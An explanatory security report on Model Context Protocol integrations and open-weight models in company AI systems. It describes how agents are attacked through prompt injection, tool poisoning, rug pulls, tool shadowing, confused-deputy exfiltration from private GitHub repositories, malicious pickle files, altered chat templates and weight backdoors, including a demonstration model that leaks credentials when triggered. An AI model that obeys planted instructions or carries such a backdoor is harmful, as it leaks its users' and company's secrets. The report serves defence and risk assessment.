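# Security risks of Model Context Protocol integrations and open-weight models in company AI systems

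## How MCP servers and open-weight models enter a company's supply chain

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, is an open standard that lets AI applications find and use outside tools and data. An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Companies adopt MCP to let an AI system act on their data, and they adopt open-weight models to run the AI system themselves. In both cases, they place material from outsiders close to source code, mail and passwords.

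MCP servers and open-weight models are both part of a company's software supply chain, which consists of the people, components and services that contribute to a program before it runs. These include the developers who write the code and the libraries it uses, and the sites that distribute those libraries. Few companies know everyone involved. An attacker who alters one component upstream can reach every company that installs it, without breaking into any of them. An MCP server is a familiar kind of component, a program whose source code someone could in principle read. A model is harder to inspect because its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, and an engineer learns very little by looking at them.

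### Agents, clients and servers

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or send a message on its own. An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The program gives the model a task and a list of available actions. The model writes the action to take next, and the program performs it and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. Coding assistants that edit files and run tests work this way.

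MCP standardises the connection between the agent and the things it acts on, so a developer can write one connector for a ticket system and use it with many AI applications. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* calls the AI application the host. The host runs a separate MCP client to maintain each connection to an MCP server, a program that offers tools or data. For example, the code editor Visual Studio Code creates two clients when it connects to one server for Sentry, an error-tracking service, and another for local files. The word "server" can mislead newcomers because it refers to a role in the exchange, and many MCP servers are small programs on the user's own laptop.

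### One tool call, from request to result

The documentation uses a weather tool as its example. Before the model can use the tool, the client asks the server which tools it has. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and a specification of the inputs, which for the weather tool are a location and a choice of units. The host combines the replies from all its connected servers into one list and makes it available to the model. The tool description, written by whoever wrote the server, therefore becomes part of the model's input.

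When the user asks about the weather in San Francisco, the model matches the question to a tool's description and writes a request with the tool's name, the city and the units. The client passes this request to the server, which runs the tool and returns a line of text, "68°F, partly cloudy, light winds from the west." The client adds that line to the model's input, and the model either answers the user or requests another tool.

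The Model Context Protocol does not require a person to approve a model's use of tools. Its current rules for tools, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), allow a model to find and call them automatically. The rules recommend that a human always be able to refuse a call and that applications show confirmation prompts, but they use "should" rather than "must" for both, which leaves implementers free to do otherwise.

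In the weather example, outside text reaches the model twice, first in the tool's description and then in its result. A weather report is fairly harmless, but a result can also be a web page, a customer's complaint or an email from a stranger. The model receives all of this text in the same stream as the user's request. Prompt injection is text from an outside source that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its user.

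Under a design principle in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host keeps the full history and enforces these boundaries. But the model processes material from all the servers together, so text from one server can influence a call to another.

### Whose permissions the tool uses

A model has no permissions of its own, so what a tool call can do depends on the program that executes it and where that program runs.

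A local server is a process on the user's machine. The host starts it and exchanges messages with it directly, without a network, using the first of the two standard transports in the specification from Model Context Protocol (2026). In a setup guide for Anthropic's Claude Desktop application, Model Context Protocol warns that a local file server runs with the permissions of the user's account and can perform any file operation the user could perform by hand. The guide's example limits the server to two folders, Desktop and Downloads, but only the server's own code enforces that limit. Unless the company adds a sandbox (a restricted environment for running a program), the operating system will let the process read whatever the user can read. According to Model Context Protocol, a local server that needs a password or key for an outside service should take it from its environment, the settings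 that the process receives when it starts.

A remote server runs on somebody else's machine and receives messages over HTTP, the protocol of the web. The usual credential is a token, a string of characters that represents a permission the user has granted. The client sends it with each request, and the server acts for the user within the limits of that permission. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes this mechanism optional, so some servers may require no token. Many remote servers also hold a second credential, for the service they connect to.

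Grants can be very wide. One case in NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance that the US National Security Agency issued in May, concerns the MCP server for GitHub, the code-hosting site. A user who connects it gives its tools blanket authority to act on the user's behalf, and the tools may then read and write across private and public repositories alike. The user may have wanted help with one project. (The protocol's maintainers tightened some of the authorization rules in July, after the NSA had published.)

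### Where servers come from

A user can install a local server by adding a few lines to a settings file. In the Claude Desktop guide, those lines name a package and a command, npx, which downloads the package from npm, the main distribution site for JavaScript code, and runs it. They also include an option that confirms the installation automatically. The example gives no version number, so a fresh installation normally gets whichever release npm offers as the latest. Adding a version number, which is called pinning, would fix the exact version that runs. Anthropic's *Getting started with local MCP servers on Claude Desktop* describes an even shorter route, using single-click packages that install about as easily as a browser extension and come from a directory of tools that Anthropic has reviewed.

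Developers might find a server through a marketplace, which can draw on the official registry. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* describes the registry as a catalogue, still in preview, that stores no server code. Each entry records a server's name and where to get it, typically npm, PyPI (the equivalent for Python) or Docker Hub, which distributes software in ready-to-run containers. Publishers must prove that they control the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name. An npm package must also contain a field that repeats the registered name, which ties the catalogue entry to the package. The registry leaves code scanning to the package sites and marketplaces, so a listing is decent evidence of who published a server but very little evidence of what the server does.

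Remote MCP servers need no installation. The user enters an address or picks a name from a menu, then logs in. The company receives no file to scan or pin, and the operator can change the program at any time. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now houses the project, MCP originally connected a single application to a process on the same machine. The July 2026 revision made remote servers much easier to run at scale, since each request now carries everything a server needs to answer it.

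Developers have adopted the protocol quickly. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) announced with the new release that the project's main software development kits, the libraries used to build clients and servers, were drawing close to half a billion downloads a month. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, puts the figure at more than 400 million, a fourfold increase since the start of the year. Anthropic also listed over 950 servers in its own directory. These figures don't measure how many companies use the protocol. Automated build systems may download the same library every time they run, so one firm can account for thousands of downloads. Firms whose staff use only remote servers through a finished application may not add any downloads to the total.

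### How a model file reaches the company

Open-weight models are the other route into a company's supply chain. A model's weights are the values it learns during training. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers send their requests to an online service. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone can inspect, modify and run the model. A fully open-source model also comes with its training code and its training data, or at least a detailed account of the data. People often call any model they can download "open source", but the distinction matters for security because a company that has only the weights can run and alter the model but cannot look up the code and data used to train it.

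Running the model in-house can keep prompts and documents on the company's own machines, but it also gives the company more work. In *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, Markovic (2026) reports on a joint paper in which Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA warn that open weights frequently arrive as bare files, so the safeguards and monitoring that often come with a closed model may be missing. Companies that host a model themselves may also have no provider to indemnify them for harmful output, according to the law firm Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026).

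An open-weight model may pass through several other parties between its developer and the company that uses it. The developer uploads the weights to a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face where people publish and download model files. The upload includes other files, such as the chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. Someone else may then download the model, fine-tune it (train it further) on programming examples, and upload the result under a new name. A repackager may compress that version by storing each number with less precision, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware, and upload it again. Fine-tuning and compression can happen in either order, and more than once. Finally, an engineer at the company picks one of the copies and loads it into an inference server, the program that keeps a model in memory and answers requests from other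 software.

Each of these people had a legitimate reason to change the files. But according to Microsoft and NVIDIA, fine-tuning or compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections without hurting its performance on tasks. A company that checks only whether the model writes good code would miss the weakened protections.

It could also miss a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour planted in a model or its files that appears only under a chosen condition, called the trigger. The security company ProjectDiscovery built a backdoor into a small open model as a demonstration. According to Markovic, the model ran inside a coding agent and handed over the project's credentials once the trigger appeared in its input. Such a model can look normal unless a test contains the trigger.

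For this reason, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to establish a model's provenance before they test its behaviour. Provenance is evidence of who made a file and whether anyone has changed it since. The usual evidence is a cryptographic signature, a code that the publisher computes from the file with a secret key and that no longer matches if a single byte changes. Legitimate changes also break the match, so the original developer's signature cannot cover a compressed copy. A company that uses such a copy needs a signature from everyone who altered the model, or it can compress the signed original itself.

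### An example company

An imaginary software company has done all of this. Its programmers use a coding agent on their laptops. The agent's model is a fine-tuned, compressed copy of an open-weight coding model, which the company downloaded from a hub and runs on its own inference server. The agent uses MCP to reach the code repository, the ticket system and the programmers' email. The repository and email connections use local MCP servers from npm, and a volunteer wrote the one for email. The ticket system's vendor runs a remote MCP server. The company now relies on the following outsiders.

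| Outside party | What the company takes from it |
|---|---|
| Model developer | The original weights, shaped by training data the company cannot inspect |
| Fine-tuner | Further training, and whatever was in that dataset |
| Repackager | The files that actually run, including the chat template |
| Model hub | Delivery of the right files, and protection of publishers' accounts |
| Authors of the inference server | The program that loads the model, with its libraries |
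| Maker of the coding agent | The host, the MCP clients and the approval prompts |
| Authors of the repository and email servers | Code on every programmer's laptop, with its libraries, and tool descriptions |
| npm and any marketplace | The right package under the right name |
| Ticket-system vendor | A remote server that can change without notice |
| Code host and email provider | The accounts and data behind the local servers |
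| Anyone who can write to the company | Text in emails, tickets and proposed code changes, which the model reads |

Unlike the others, the last row lists people nobody at the company chose. When a customer files a ticket, the customer's words enter the model's input alongside the programmer's, even though the customer is not a supplier in the usual sense.

The credentials within reach are these.

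| Credential | Where it sits | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Repository token | Settings on the laptop | Possibly every repository the programmer can use |
| Mailbox token | Settings on the laptop | Reading and sending mail as the programmer |
| Ticket-system token | The coding agent | Customer reports and their attachments |
| The programmer's other keys | Files on the laptop | Cloud accounts, internal machines, the right to publish packages |
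| The inference server's own account | The machine that runs the model | The company's hub login, parts of the internal network, everyone's prompts |

Only the first three were planned. The fourth arises because the local servers run under the programmer's account. Without a sandbox, the volunteer's email server can therefore also open the settings file that holds the repository token. Mailbox access can also give access to other accounts, since many other services will send a password-reset link to that address.

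## What the design of MCP allows an attacker to do

Security researchers found most of the known attacks on MCP by reading the specification, or by writing a harmful server and connecting it to an ordinary client. This work can show that an attack is possible and what the attacker needs beforehand. The protocol itself does little to prevent such attacks. Its documentation recommends security practices to developers, but it also includes a sentence that the NSA quotes in its guidance: "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level." The protocol defines the format of messages, so a well-formed tool call doesn't show whether the host showed the user a prompt or whether the user read it.

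### Tool poisoning

Tool poisoning is prompt injection placed in a tool's description or other metadata. The attacker must control one server's descriptions, either by writing the server or by taking over an existing one, and the host must connect both to that server and to something worth stealing. The host loads every connected server's descriptions into the model's input, so the poisoned description appears beside the user's request even if nobody ever uses the tool. The description can include instructions for how the model should use another tool.

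Christian Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* locates the failure of trust at the point where the server passes a tool description to the model. It recommends treating tool descriptions as code, which teams review, version, test and monitor. A language model can act on a description as readily as on the user's request, although developers might naturally think of it as documentation, which can be wrong but can't trigger actions.

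Researchers at the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated the attack with WhatsApp. According to the NSA, the client was connected to a trusted third-party server for WhatsApp and a malicious server. The malicious server's tool descriptions changed how the client behaved, and the client disclosed WhatsApp message data without telling the user or asking for approval. The NSA's account doesn't mention any victims.

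The attack did not depend on a bug in the WhatsApp server, and the malicious server never had to contact it. MCP's design principle that servers should not see into each other could hold throughout, because the malicious server's influence reached the WhatsApp server through the model. A company that reviewed only the WhatsApp server would have found nothing wrong.

An attacker can put the same kind of instruction in a tool's result, such as a web page or a support ticket. The NSA also warns that when one agent's output becomes another agent's input, the planted text can be passed on with it. A poisoned description is more persistent than a poisoned result because it can reach the model in every conversation for which the host loads that server's tools, whereas a poisoned ticket reaches the model only when an agent reads it.

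### Rug pulls

The malicious server in the WhatsApp demonstration also used a rug pull, which is a harmful change made after the user has approved a server. It presented a harmless description at installation and switched to a harmful one after its second use. A careful user who read the description before approving the server would have seen nothing suspicious.

A rug pull requires a host that asks for approval only once and a server that can change afterwards. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server*, a threat model for a server that connects to the company's password and key store, describes the attack for remote servers, whose operators can change tools and descriptions at will. Local servers can change too, because the host may load a new release of an unpinned package the next time it starts the server. Pinning keeps the package's code the same, but that code may still fetch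 its tool descriptions from the author's website each time it runs.

The failure occurs when the host applies an old approval to something the user has never seen. The NSA found that a server the user already trusts can often gain new capabilities or access to new data without further approval, and that users often don't learn of the change. Most such changes are innocent, such as a vendor rewording its descriptions to help models choose the right tool. A vendor may do this every week, and users who had to approve every rewording would soon stop reading the approval prompts.

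The July 2026 revision of MCP gives clients a better chance to notice when a tool list has changed. According to Model Context Protocol's account of the release candidate, each tool list now includes how long the client may treat it as fresh. The maintainers added this to save traffic, but a client that fetches a new list can also compare it with the old one. The host's developers decide whether the client does so and whether it then asks the user.

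### Colliding tool names

Suppose the example company's email server offers a tool called "send_message", and a programmer later connects a meeting-notes server with a tool of the same name. When the model calls "send_message" to send an email, the client has to select one of the two servers, and that server receives the text of the email.

According to the NSA, MCP clients often have no way to specify a unique identifier for a tool and no strict rule for resolving duplicates. An attacker who runs a server on the same host can therefore copy the name of a trusted tool and may receive its calls. The names are easy to find for any open-source server. If the client picks the attacker's tool, the attacker gets the contents of the call and can invent the reply, which the model will read as the trusted tool's answer. HashiCorp calls this tool shadowing.

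Some programs that coordinate tools look up missing names automatically, in public registries or among modules on the same machine. A colliding name can then make the program load the attacker's code.

The official registry ties each server's name to a GitHub account or web domain, but the server's author still chooses the names of its tools, so two servers can offer tools with the same name. A client can remove this ambiguity by adding the server's name to each tool's name. The attacker would then have to persuade the model to choose the wrong tool, which is a form of tool poisoning.

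### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority can trick. An agent that holds a GitHub token is an obvious candidate, and Invariant Labs used one in another demonstration. According to the NSA, the GitHub server's blanket access made it possible to read sensitive content from a private repository and publish it in a public one without the user knowing or intending it.

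The attacker does not have to steal a password. Every call carries a valid token, and GitHub cannot check who originated the request, so it has no reason to refuse. The attack can start with text as ordinary as a bug report, which strangers can usually file on a public repository and a coding agent may well read. NSA lists this demonstration under "real-world" security issues, a heading that covers risks that have been identified as well as those that have been exploited.

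A token for a single repository would have limited the damage. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends that servers begin with a minimal set of permissions and ask for more when an operation needs them. But a client often can't tell which permissions it will need. If the server doesn't specify any when it first asks the client to log in, the client requests every permission the server lists as available. The maintainers leave the choice to the user at the consent screen, so a server author who lists every permission will tend to receive very powerful tokens unless the user reads the screen and objects.

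Another version of the attack needs no language model and affects remote MCP servers that pass requests to another company's service. Suppose the ticket-system vendor's server also reads the programmers' calendars, which a separate company hosts. The attack then runs as follows.

1. The vendor's server uses one fixed identity with the calendar company, whichever programmer it is acting for.
2. A programmer logs in normally and consents. The calendar company stores a cookie in the programmer's browser to remember this.
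3. The attacker registers a new MCP client with the vendor's server, which accepts registrations from anyone, and gives an address of the attacker's own for the reply.
4. The attacker sends the programmer a link that starts a login for this new client. The calendar company finds its cookie, recognises an identity the programmer has already approved, and skips the consent screen.
5. The vendor's server sends an authorization code, a short-lived string that a client exchanges for a token, to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges it and can now reach the calendar as the programmer.

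The attack works only if the vendor's server also lacks its own consent screen, so that in the fourth step consent to one client counts as consent to another. The official guidance therefore requires such a server to ask the user to approve each MCP client separately, and to show the client's name, the permissions and the address that will receive the reply.

Some servers create a related problem by forwarding whatever token the client sends to the service behind them, without checking that the token was issued for the server. Someone who has stolen a token elsewhere can then use the server as a relay. The service's logs may show the wrong party making the request, and any limits the server should have applied may never take effect. The specification forbids this practice and requires servers to reject any token that was not issued for them.

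### Commands that run when a server starts

The host starts a local MCP server by running a command from a settings file. Anyone who can change that file, or the package that the command runs, can execute their own code with the user's permissions. The code runs before the first request, so the attack doesn't involve the model or require the server to offer any tools.

A flaw in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, let a stranger supply the settings. In tests, Mill and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-61260 — OpenAI Codex CLI*, found that a file in a software project could direct Codex to use settings stored in the same project instead of the user's own. If those settings listed an MCP server, Codex ran the server's command as soon as the developer started Codex in that project, without asking for approval or checking what the command was.

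The attacker needed to get two files into a project, for example through a proposed change that somebody accepted. The victim then only had to download the project and start Codex in it, which is a normal way to begin work. Mill and Vanunu, of the security company Check Point, first had the command create a harmless file. They then replaced that command with one that opened a remote connection to the machine, which also ran without a prompt. An automated build system that started Codex on the same files would have been vulnerable too.

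Codex trusted a configuration based on its location and did not check its contents. An attacker could submit a harmless server entry and change the command after the project's maintainers had accepted it, which amounts to a rug pull in a settings file. Check Point reported the flaw on 7 August 2025. OpenAI fixed it on 20 August, in version 0.23.0, by preventing a project's files from redirecting Codex to their own configuration. The published work describes a demonstration and reports no attacks.

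The official MCP guidance now requires hosts that let users add a local server with one click to show the exact command in full, warn that it will run code on the user's machine, and wait for approval. Many users will not know what the command does, but showing it gives those who do a chance to refuse.

### The dispute over OX Security's disclosure

In April 2026, a public argument began over who should guard this command. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* announced a "critical, systemic vulnerability at the core of" MCP. The company blamed the way the official software libraries, created by Anthropic, start local servers over stdio, the transport that connects two programs on one machine.

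The parties agree about what the code does. OX Security's technical account, *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, describes how the library runs a command supplied by a developer, then waits for a response from an MCP server. If the command starts something else, the library returns an error, but only after the command has run.

They disagree about whether this is a flaw. OX Security calls it an architectural decision that exposes every developer who builds on the libraries, with no warning. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* is the closest thing to a written answer, though it is a general document that does not mention OX. It treats starting a server as allowing that server to run any code, so the library does not try to protect the client and the server from each other: "The SDK's stdio transport is not a sandbox." This reasoning assumes that whoever writes the command is entitled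 to run commands on that machine.

The assumption is usually sound on a programmer's own laptop, but OX's best evidence comes from products where it fails. LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, let visitors obtain a session token without logging in and then add their own server command. OX found more than 915 copies of it on the public internet. Letta AI's website offered only network transports in its menu, but its backend still accepted stdio, so OX was able to run commands on the company's production servers by altering a request. In the code editor Windsurf, text from a web page could lead the agent to rewrite its own MCP settings, and the new command ran without the user clicking anything.

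In each product, an outsider gained control of a setting that the library expects the machine's owner to control. Smimite, who audited an MCP server in response, writes in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory* that the technical finding is narrower than the headline suggests. That seems right, because the evidence suggests that many application developers independently made the same mistake, which the library made easy to make. It does not show that a stranger can attack any program that uses stdio.

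The 200,000 figure has much weaker support than the product findings. OX's announcement does not explain how it reached "up to 200,000 vulnerable instances". VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reports that the researchers found 7,000 servers on public addresses with stdio active and extrapolated the total "from that ratio", but it does not say what number the 7,000 was compared with. Even the 7,000 may not all be vulnerable, since an attacker also needs some way to influence the command. The 200,000 is best read as a guess about how many installations might use stdio.

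OX proposed that developers define the permitted commands in advance and let users choose only from that list. Alternatively, the library could require an explicit setting, labelled unsafe in its name, before running arbitrary commands. OX claimed that a change in the official libraries would have protected millions of users instantly, but its own tests cast doubt on this. Flowise, another tool for building AI applications, already allowed only certain programs, and OX bypassed the restriction through the arguments of a permitted one. A list would have to cover complete commands, including their arguments, and a desktop application that lets users install any server they want can't define such a list in advance. The explicit setting would take very little work to add and would make the danger visible to a developer or reviewer, but it would not block anything by itself.

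Anthropic declined to change the design. The only word VentureBeat could attribute to Anthropic on the record was "expected", which Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed* also reports. According to OX, Anthropic regarded the behaviour as a secure default and checking input as the developer's job. VentureBeat gives a fuller defence, without tying it to an Anthropic statement: stdio exists to launch local programs, so restricting it would either break it or move the danger into the program it launches. Nine days after OX first made contact in January 2026, Anthropic added advice to its security documentation to use stdio adapters with caution, which OX's researchers said "didn't fix anything."

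OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists LangChain, NVIDIA and an Amazon project among the others that rejected the reports. Some vendors replied that their product is meant to run the user's code, some that downstream developers are responsible, and some that a sandbox contains the damage. OX accepted that a sandbox protects other customers' data, though an attacker could still use the machine to mine cryptocurrency. LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT fixed their own products, but those fixes don't protect other applications that pass untrusted input to the same library function.

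### How authorization developed

Remote servers have a different problem: they need to verify who is calling, and MCP initially specified no way to do this. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) traces the later rules through the official changelogs.

| Version | Change |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No authorization framework; each developer decides what to do |
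| March 2025 | A framework that follows OAuth 2.1 |
| June 2025 | Clients must name the server for which they want a token |
| November 2025 | A client can identify itself through a document at a web address |
| 28 July 2026 | Clients must check who issued a login response; open self-registration becomes deprecated |

OAuth is a standard that lets a user authorize a program to act for them at another service without giving it their password. The user logs in at an authorization server, which issues a token that the program presents to the service. Authorization remains optional in MCP, so OAuth protects only the servers whose developers adopt it.

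The June 2025 change produces audience-bound tokens. The client names the server it wants to use, the authorization server writes that name into the token, and every other server should refuse the token. Suppose the volunteer who wrote the company's email server also ran a malicious remote server. Without the restriction, that server might obtain a token meant for the ticket system and use it there. The restriction lets the ticket system recognise a token issued for a different server. This protection works only if the receiving server checks the name in the token, and servers that pass on tokens don't check it.

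Issuer validation, which the July 2026 revision requires, protects an earlier step. An MCP client may deal with dozens of authorization servers, and an attacker may control one of them. In a mix-up attack, the attacker confuses the client about which server it is dealing with. The user logs in at an honest server, but the client sends the resulting code to the attacker, who can exchange it for a token. To prevent this, the honest server includes its identity in the response, and the client stops if that identity differs from the one it recorded before the login began.

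An older OAuth protection called PKCE doesn't help here. It requires the client to present a secret along with the code, but a client tricked by this attack sends both to the attacker. Issuer validation also has a gap, because a legitimate server may leave its identity out of the response. The release candidate tells authorization servers to include it, but leaves it to a future version to make clients reject responses without it.

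Neither measure stops the GitHub attack, because the agent presents the right token, from the right issuer, to the right server, but uses it for the wrong purpose.

A malicious server can also exploit the login process. To find out where the user should log in, a client fetches web addresses that the server supplies. Model Context Protocol's security guidance warns that those addresses can point inside the company's network, including to the internal service from which cloud machines collect their credentials. A client that runs in a company's data centre can therefore make requests for the attacker that the attacker could not make from outside. The identity documents introduced in November 2025 prove that a client's publisher controls a web domain, but not which program on a laptop is waiting for the reply.

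### State handles in the July 2026 version

The July revision removed sessions from the protocol. A server used to give each client a session number, which the software sent back without showing it to the model. Now a server that has to remember something, such as a half-finished order, creates an identifier called a state handle and returns it in a tool's result. The model reads the handle and includes it in the next call. The maintainers consider this visibility an advantage because the model can pass handles between tools and reason about them.

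Kale (2026), who builds agent systems for companies, warns in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that prompt injection can reach anything in the conversation. An instruction planted in a ticket could lead the model to send a handle to an attacker, who could then present it to the server. Kale describes such a handle as a valid credential.

A handle proves identity only if the server treats it as proof. The official guidance says a server must not do this, and should tie each handle to the user who received it. An attacker who steals a handle but has a different login then cannot use it. But tying handles to users is only a recommendation, and servers without logins have no user to tie them to. Even a correct check does not help if the planted text gets the victim's own agent to use the handle, because the request then comes from the rightful user. Kale has identified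 a weakness in careless servers, though the headline suggests that all servers have it. Attackers could also steal session numbers under the older versions of the protocol.

Kale raises a second concern about MCP Apps, an extension that lets a server display interactive pages inside the AI application. An attacker might store a harmful script through one tool and have it run when another user opens the page. The host must isolate these pages from the rest of the application, and Kale accepts that this would limit the damage. Any action from a page also goes through the same consent process as an ordinary tool call.

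### The gaps NSA identified

NSA's guidance, which predates the July revision, criticizes MCP's adoption for outpacing its security model and the specification for leaving too much to implementers. Several of the gaps concern identity. The protocol did not tie a session to a particular person, and a client and server had no way to exchange roles at the start, such as one that can read records but not delete them. NSA also found that many implementations have no authentication.

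The core specification did not require tokens to expire, and it did not define how a server should revoke them or detect their reuse. A thief could therefore keep using a stolen token for as long as the server's developer allowed. Logging was also up to the developer, and NSA found that many implementations keep minimal logs or none. After an attack like the GitHub demonstration, a company might be unable to determine which text led to which call. NSA also warned about servers that do not separate one task's data from another's, and about floods of requests or needlessly complex tasks that exhaust a server's resources.

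The July revision addresses some of these problems. NSA had objected that MCP lets servers make requests of clients, reversing the usual pattern. A server may now do so only while it is handling a request from that client, so a prompt to the user always follows from something the user or the agent started. The revision also standardises the labels that let a company trace one call through several systems. However, it deprecates MCP's own logging feature in favour of general-purpose tools, so developers still decide what to record. Because sessions have been replaced by handles, the server's developer also has to determine who owns each handle.

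The MCP specification can't show how often any of these attacks happen. The calendar attack needs a server that meets all its conditions, and the specification doesn't show how many servers do. Tool poisoning needs a hostile server, a valuable server alongside it, and a model that follows the planted text. OX counted the LangFlow installations that an attacker could reach, but gave no evidence of how many were attacked.

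## What a downloaded model can carry

The coding model that an engineer at the example company downloaded came as a folder of files. The largest files hold the weights. The others include settings, the chat template and sometimes Python code that the publisher wrote for the model. The engineer then loaded the folder into an inference server made by someone else. Each part can cause harm in its own way, so someone who checks one part learns little about whether the others are safe.

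| Part | When the harm occurs | What it can reach | Could reading the file reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight file in a format that can run code | On loading | Everything open to the account that loads it | Often, with the right tool |
| Custom loading code | On loading, and possibly on every request | Everything open to the account that loads it | Yes, if a programmer reviews it |
| Chat template | On every request, or only on a trigger | The model's answers and tool calls | Yes, it is readable text |
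| The weights themselves | On any request, or only on a trigger | The model's answers and tool calls | No |
| Inference server | When an attacker can send it a request or a malformed file | Everyone's prompts and the server's own account | No, the flaw is in a separate program |

### Weight files that run code

Many developers save models with pickle, a part of the Python programming language that turns objects in a program's memory into a file and back. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a pickle file as a sequence of instructions for a small interpreter inside Python. Some instructions create numbers and lists, while others import a Python function by name and call it to rebuild more complicated objects. An attacker can therefore write a file that calls a function for running system commands, and Python will run the attacker's command while loading the model, before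 anyone has sent a prompt.

The command runs with the permissions of the account that loads the file. If the engineer first tries the model on a laptop, those permissions may include access to cloud accounts and the right to publish packages. On the inference server, they include access to the company's hub login and all users' prompts. Researchers have found pickle files on Hugging Face that collected details about the machine, stole credentials or gave the attacker a remote command line. Security specialists have warned publicly about pickle since 2011.

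Hugging Face released the safetensors format in September 2022 as a safer alternative. A safetensors file stores only the values of the weights, so loading it requires very few kinds of operation. Independent auditors have examined the format. TensorFlow SavedModel and ONNX pose an intermediate risk because they allow operations that an attacker could abuse in certain settings, though Kellas and colleagues report no real attacks that did so.

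When Kellas and colleagues last measured pickle use, in March 2025, about 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained a pickle file. That figure includes image and audio models, so the share among large language models may be quite different. Many repositories held both pickle and safetensors files, because publishers often keep the old file after converting it. An engineer who sees a safetensors file still has to check which file the software will load. More than 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel were available only as pickle files, so a well-known publisher doesn't guarantee a safe format.

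A tool can inspect a pickle file without running it and list the functions the file would call. Scanners compare those functions with a list of dangerous ones, so they can miss attacks that use other functions. Kellas and colleagues got two test models past two leading scanners. Scanners also raise false alarms. Hugging Face's scanner flagged a text-analysis model with over a million downloads. The researchers could establish that it was harmless only by reviewing its operations by hand and then reading the source code of the library behind it, which few companies would do for every download.

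A restricted loader instead refuses any function outside a short list of permitted ones. PyTorch, the main library for developing models, has used such a loader by default since version 2.6. But the restricted loader could not open at least one model in 219 of the 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories the researchers examined. Some library maintainers have turned the protection off to keep such models working, so their users get the unrestricted loader without having chosen it. Similarly, *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that developers' code often loads vulnerable models without any explicit security decision, and that the documentation often doesn't call for one.

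### Custom loading code

A model with an unusual design may need code that the standard software lacks, so its publisher includes Python files in the model's folder. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, runs those files only if the user turns on a setting called "trust_remote_code". The model's web page may offer a command with the setting already on, and an engineer in a hurry may well copy it.

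This code can do everything a malicious pickle file can, even if the weights are in safetensors format. It can also remain active after loading, because some of it runs the model's calculations on every prompt.

A programmer can read the code, which is an advantage over the weights, but the review covers only the version they read. If the company has not pinned that version, the library may fetch newer code when the server next starts, just as a host may fetch a newer release of an unpinned MCP server.

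### The chat template

The chat template runs on every request. It marks who wrote each message and usually adds the list of tools. Because it can contain conditions and loops, it can also add a sentence that nobody in the conversation wrote, either every time or only when a certain word appears. It can put that sentence where the company's own instructions normally go, and models are trained to give those instructions extra weight.

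The repackager who compressed the company's model could have changed the template without altering the compressed weights. Someone who tested the same weights with the original template would find nothing wrong. With the altered template, the coding agent might recommend a package the attacker controls, or copy a settings file into an email. Whoever altered the template gains influence over whatever the agent can reach, which at the example company means code, tickets and mail.

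A template should not be able to open files itself, because the inference software should run it in a sandbox. Without a sandbox, a malicious template can be as dangerous as custom loading code.

Templates are short enough for a person to read, and the company can compare its copy with the original developer's. A difference doesn't prove an attack, since repackagers sometimes correct mistakes, but somebody should be able to explain each changed line. A GGUF model file contains both the template and the weights, so the reviewer has to extract the template first.

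### The weights

A backdoor in the weights can change only the text the model produces, so the damage depends on what people and programs do with that text. In the ProjectDiscovery demonstration, the model ran inside Codex CLI, whose tools let it leak a project's credentials.

At the example company, a customer's ticket could contain the trigger. The model might then write a tool call that sends a key to an outside address, or put a subtle security flaw into code that a programmer had requested. The flaw would not require a tool call, because the programmer would save the code and perhaps publish it.

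Nobody can find such a backdoor by reading the numbers. Comparing the file with the original developer's copy doesn't help much, because legitimate fine-tuning and compression can also change a very large share of the numbers. Markovic quotes ProjectDiscovery's researchers as writing that "almost nothing you run today would notice" a backdoor like theirs. The difficulty they describe is real, although they tested a small model and their employer sells security tools. Researchers are working on detection, and Microsoft's *Security management*, a page of blog summaries, announces a scanner designed to find backdoored language models at scale.

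### The inference server

The inference server is networked software, so it can have a security flaw even if the model is sound. An attacker who can reach the server might exploit a bug, or simply use the server if the company never set up a login. An attacker who controls the server can read everyone's prompts, including the source code and customer reports that agents put into them, and can rewrite the answers so that the programmers' agents receive tool calls the model never produced.

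Even a model file in a format that holds only numbers can be used in an attack, because a program has to read it and a deliberately malformed file can exploit a bug in that program. The company has to check its model server's version against published vulnerabilities and install updates. Pinning the server to an old version for years would leave known flaws unfixed.

### Four problems that people confuse

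If a stranger obtains the company's repository token and the investigation points to the model, "the model was compromised" could describe several different events. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would have happened if the company had used the original developer's signed copy.

| Problem | What sets it off | What the original copy would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Malware in a model file | Loading the file | Load without running the attacker's code |
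| Backdoor in the weights | The trigger | Ignore the trigger, unless the developer planted the backdoor |
| Safety training removed or weakened by later changes | An ordinary harmful request | Refuse more often |
| An ordinary model that is easily misled | Persuasive or deceptive text | Make the same mistake |

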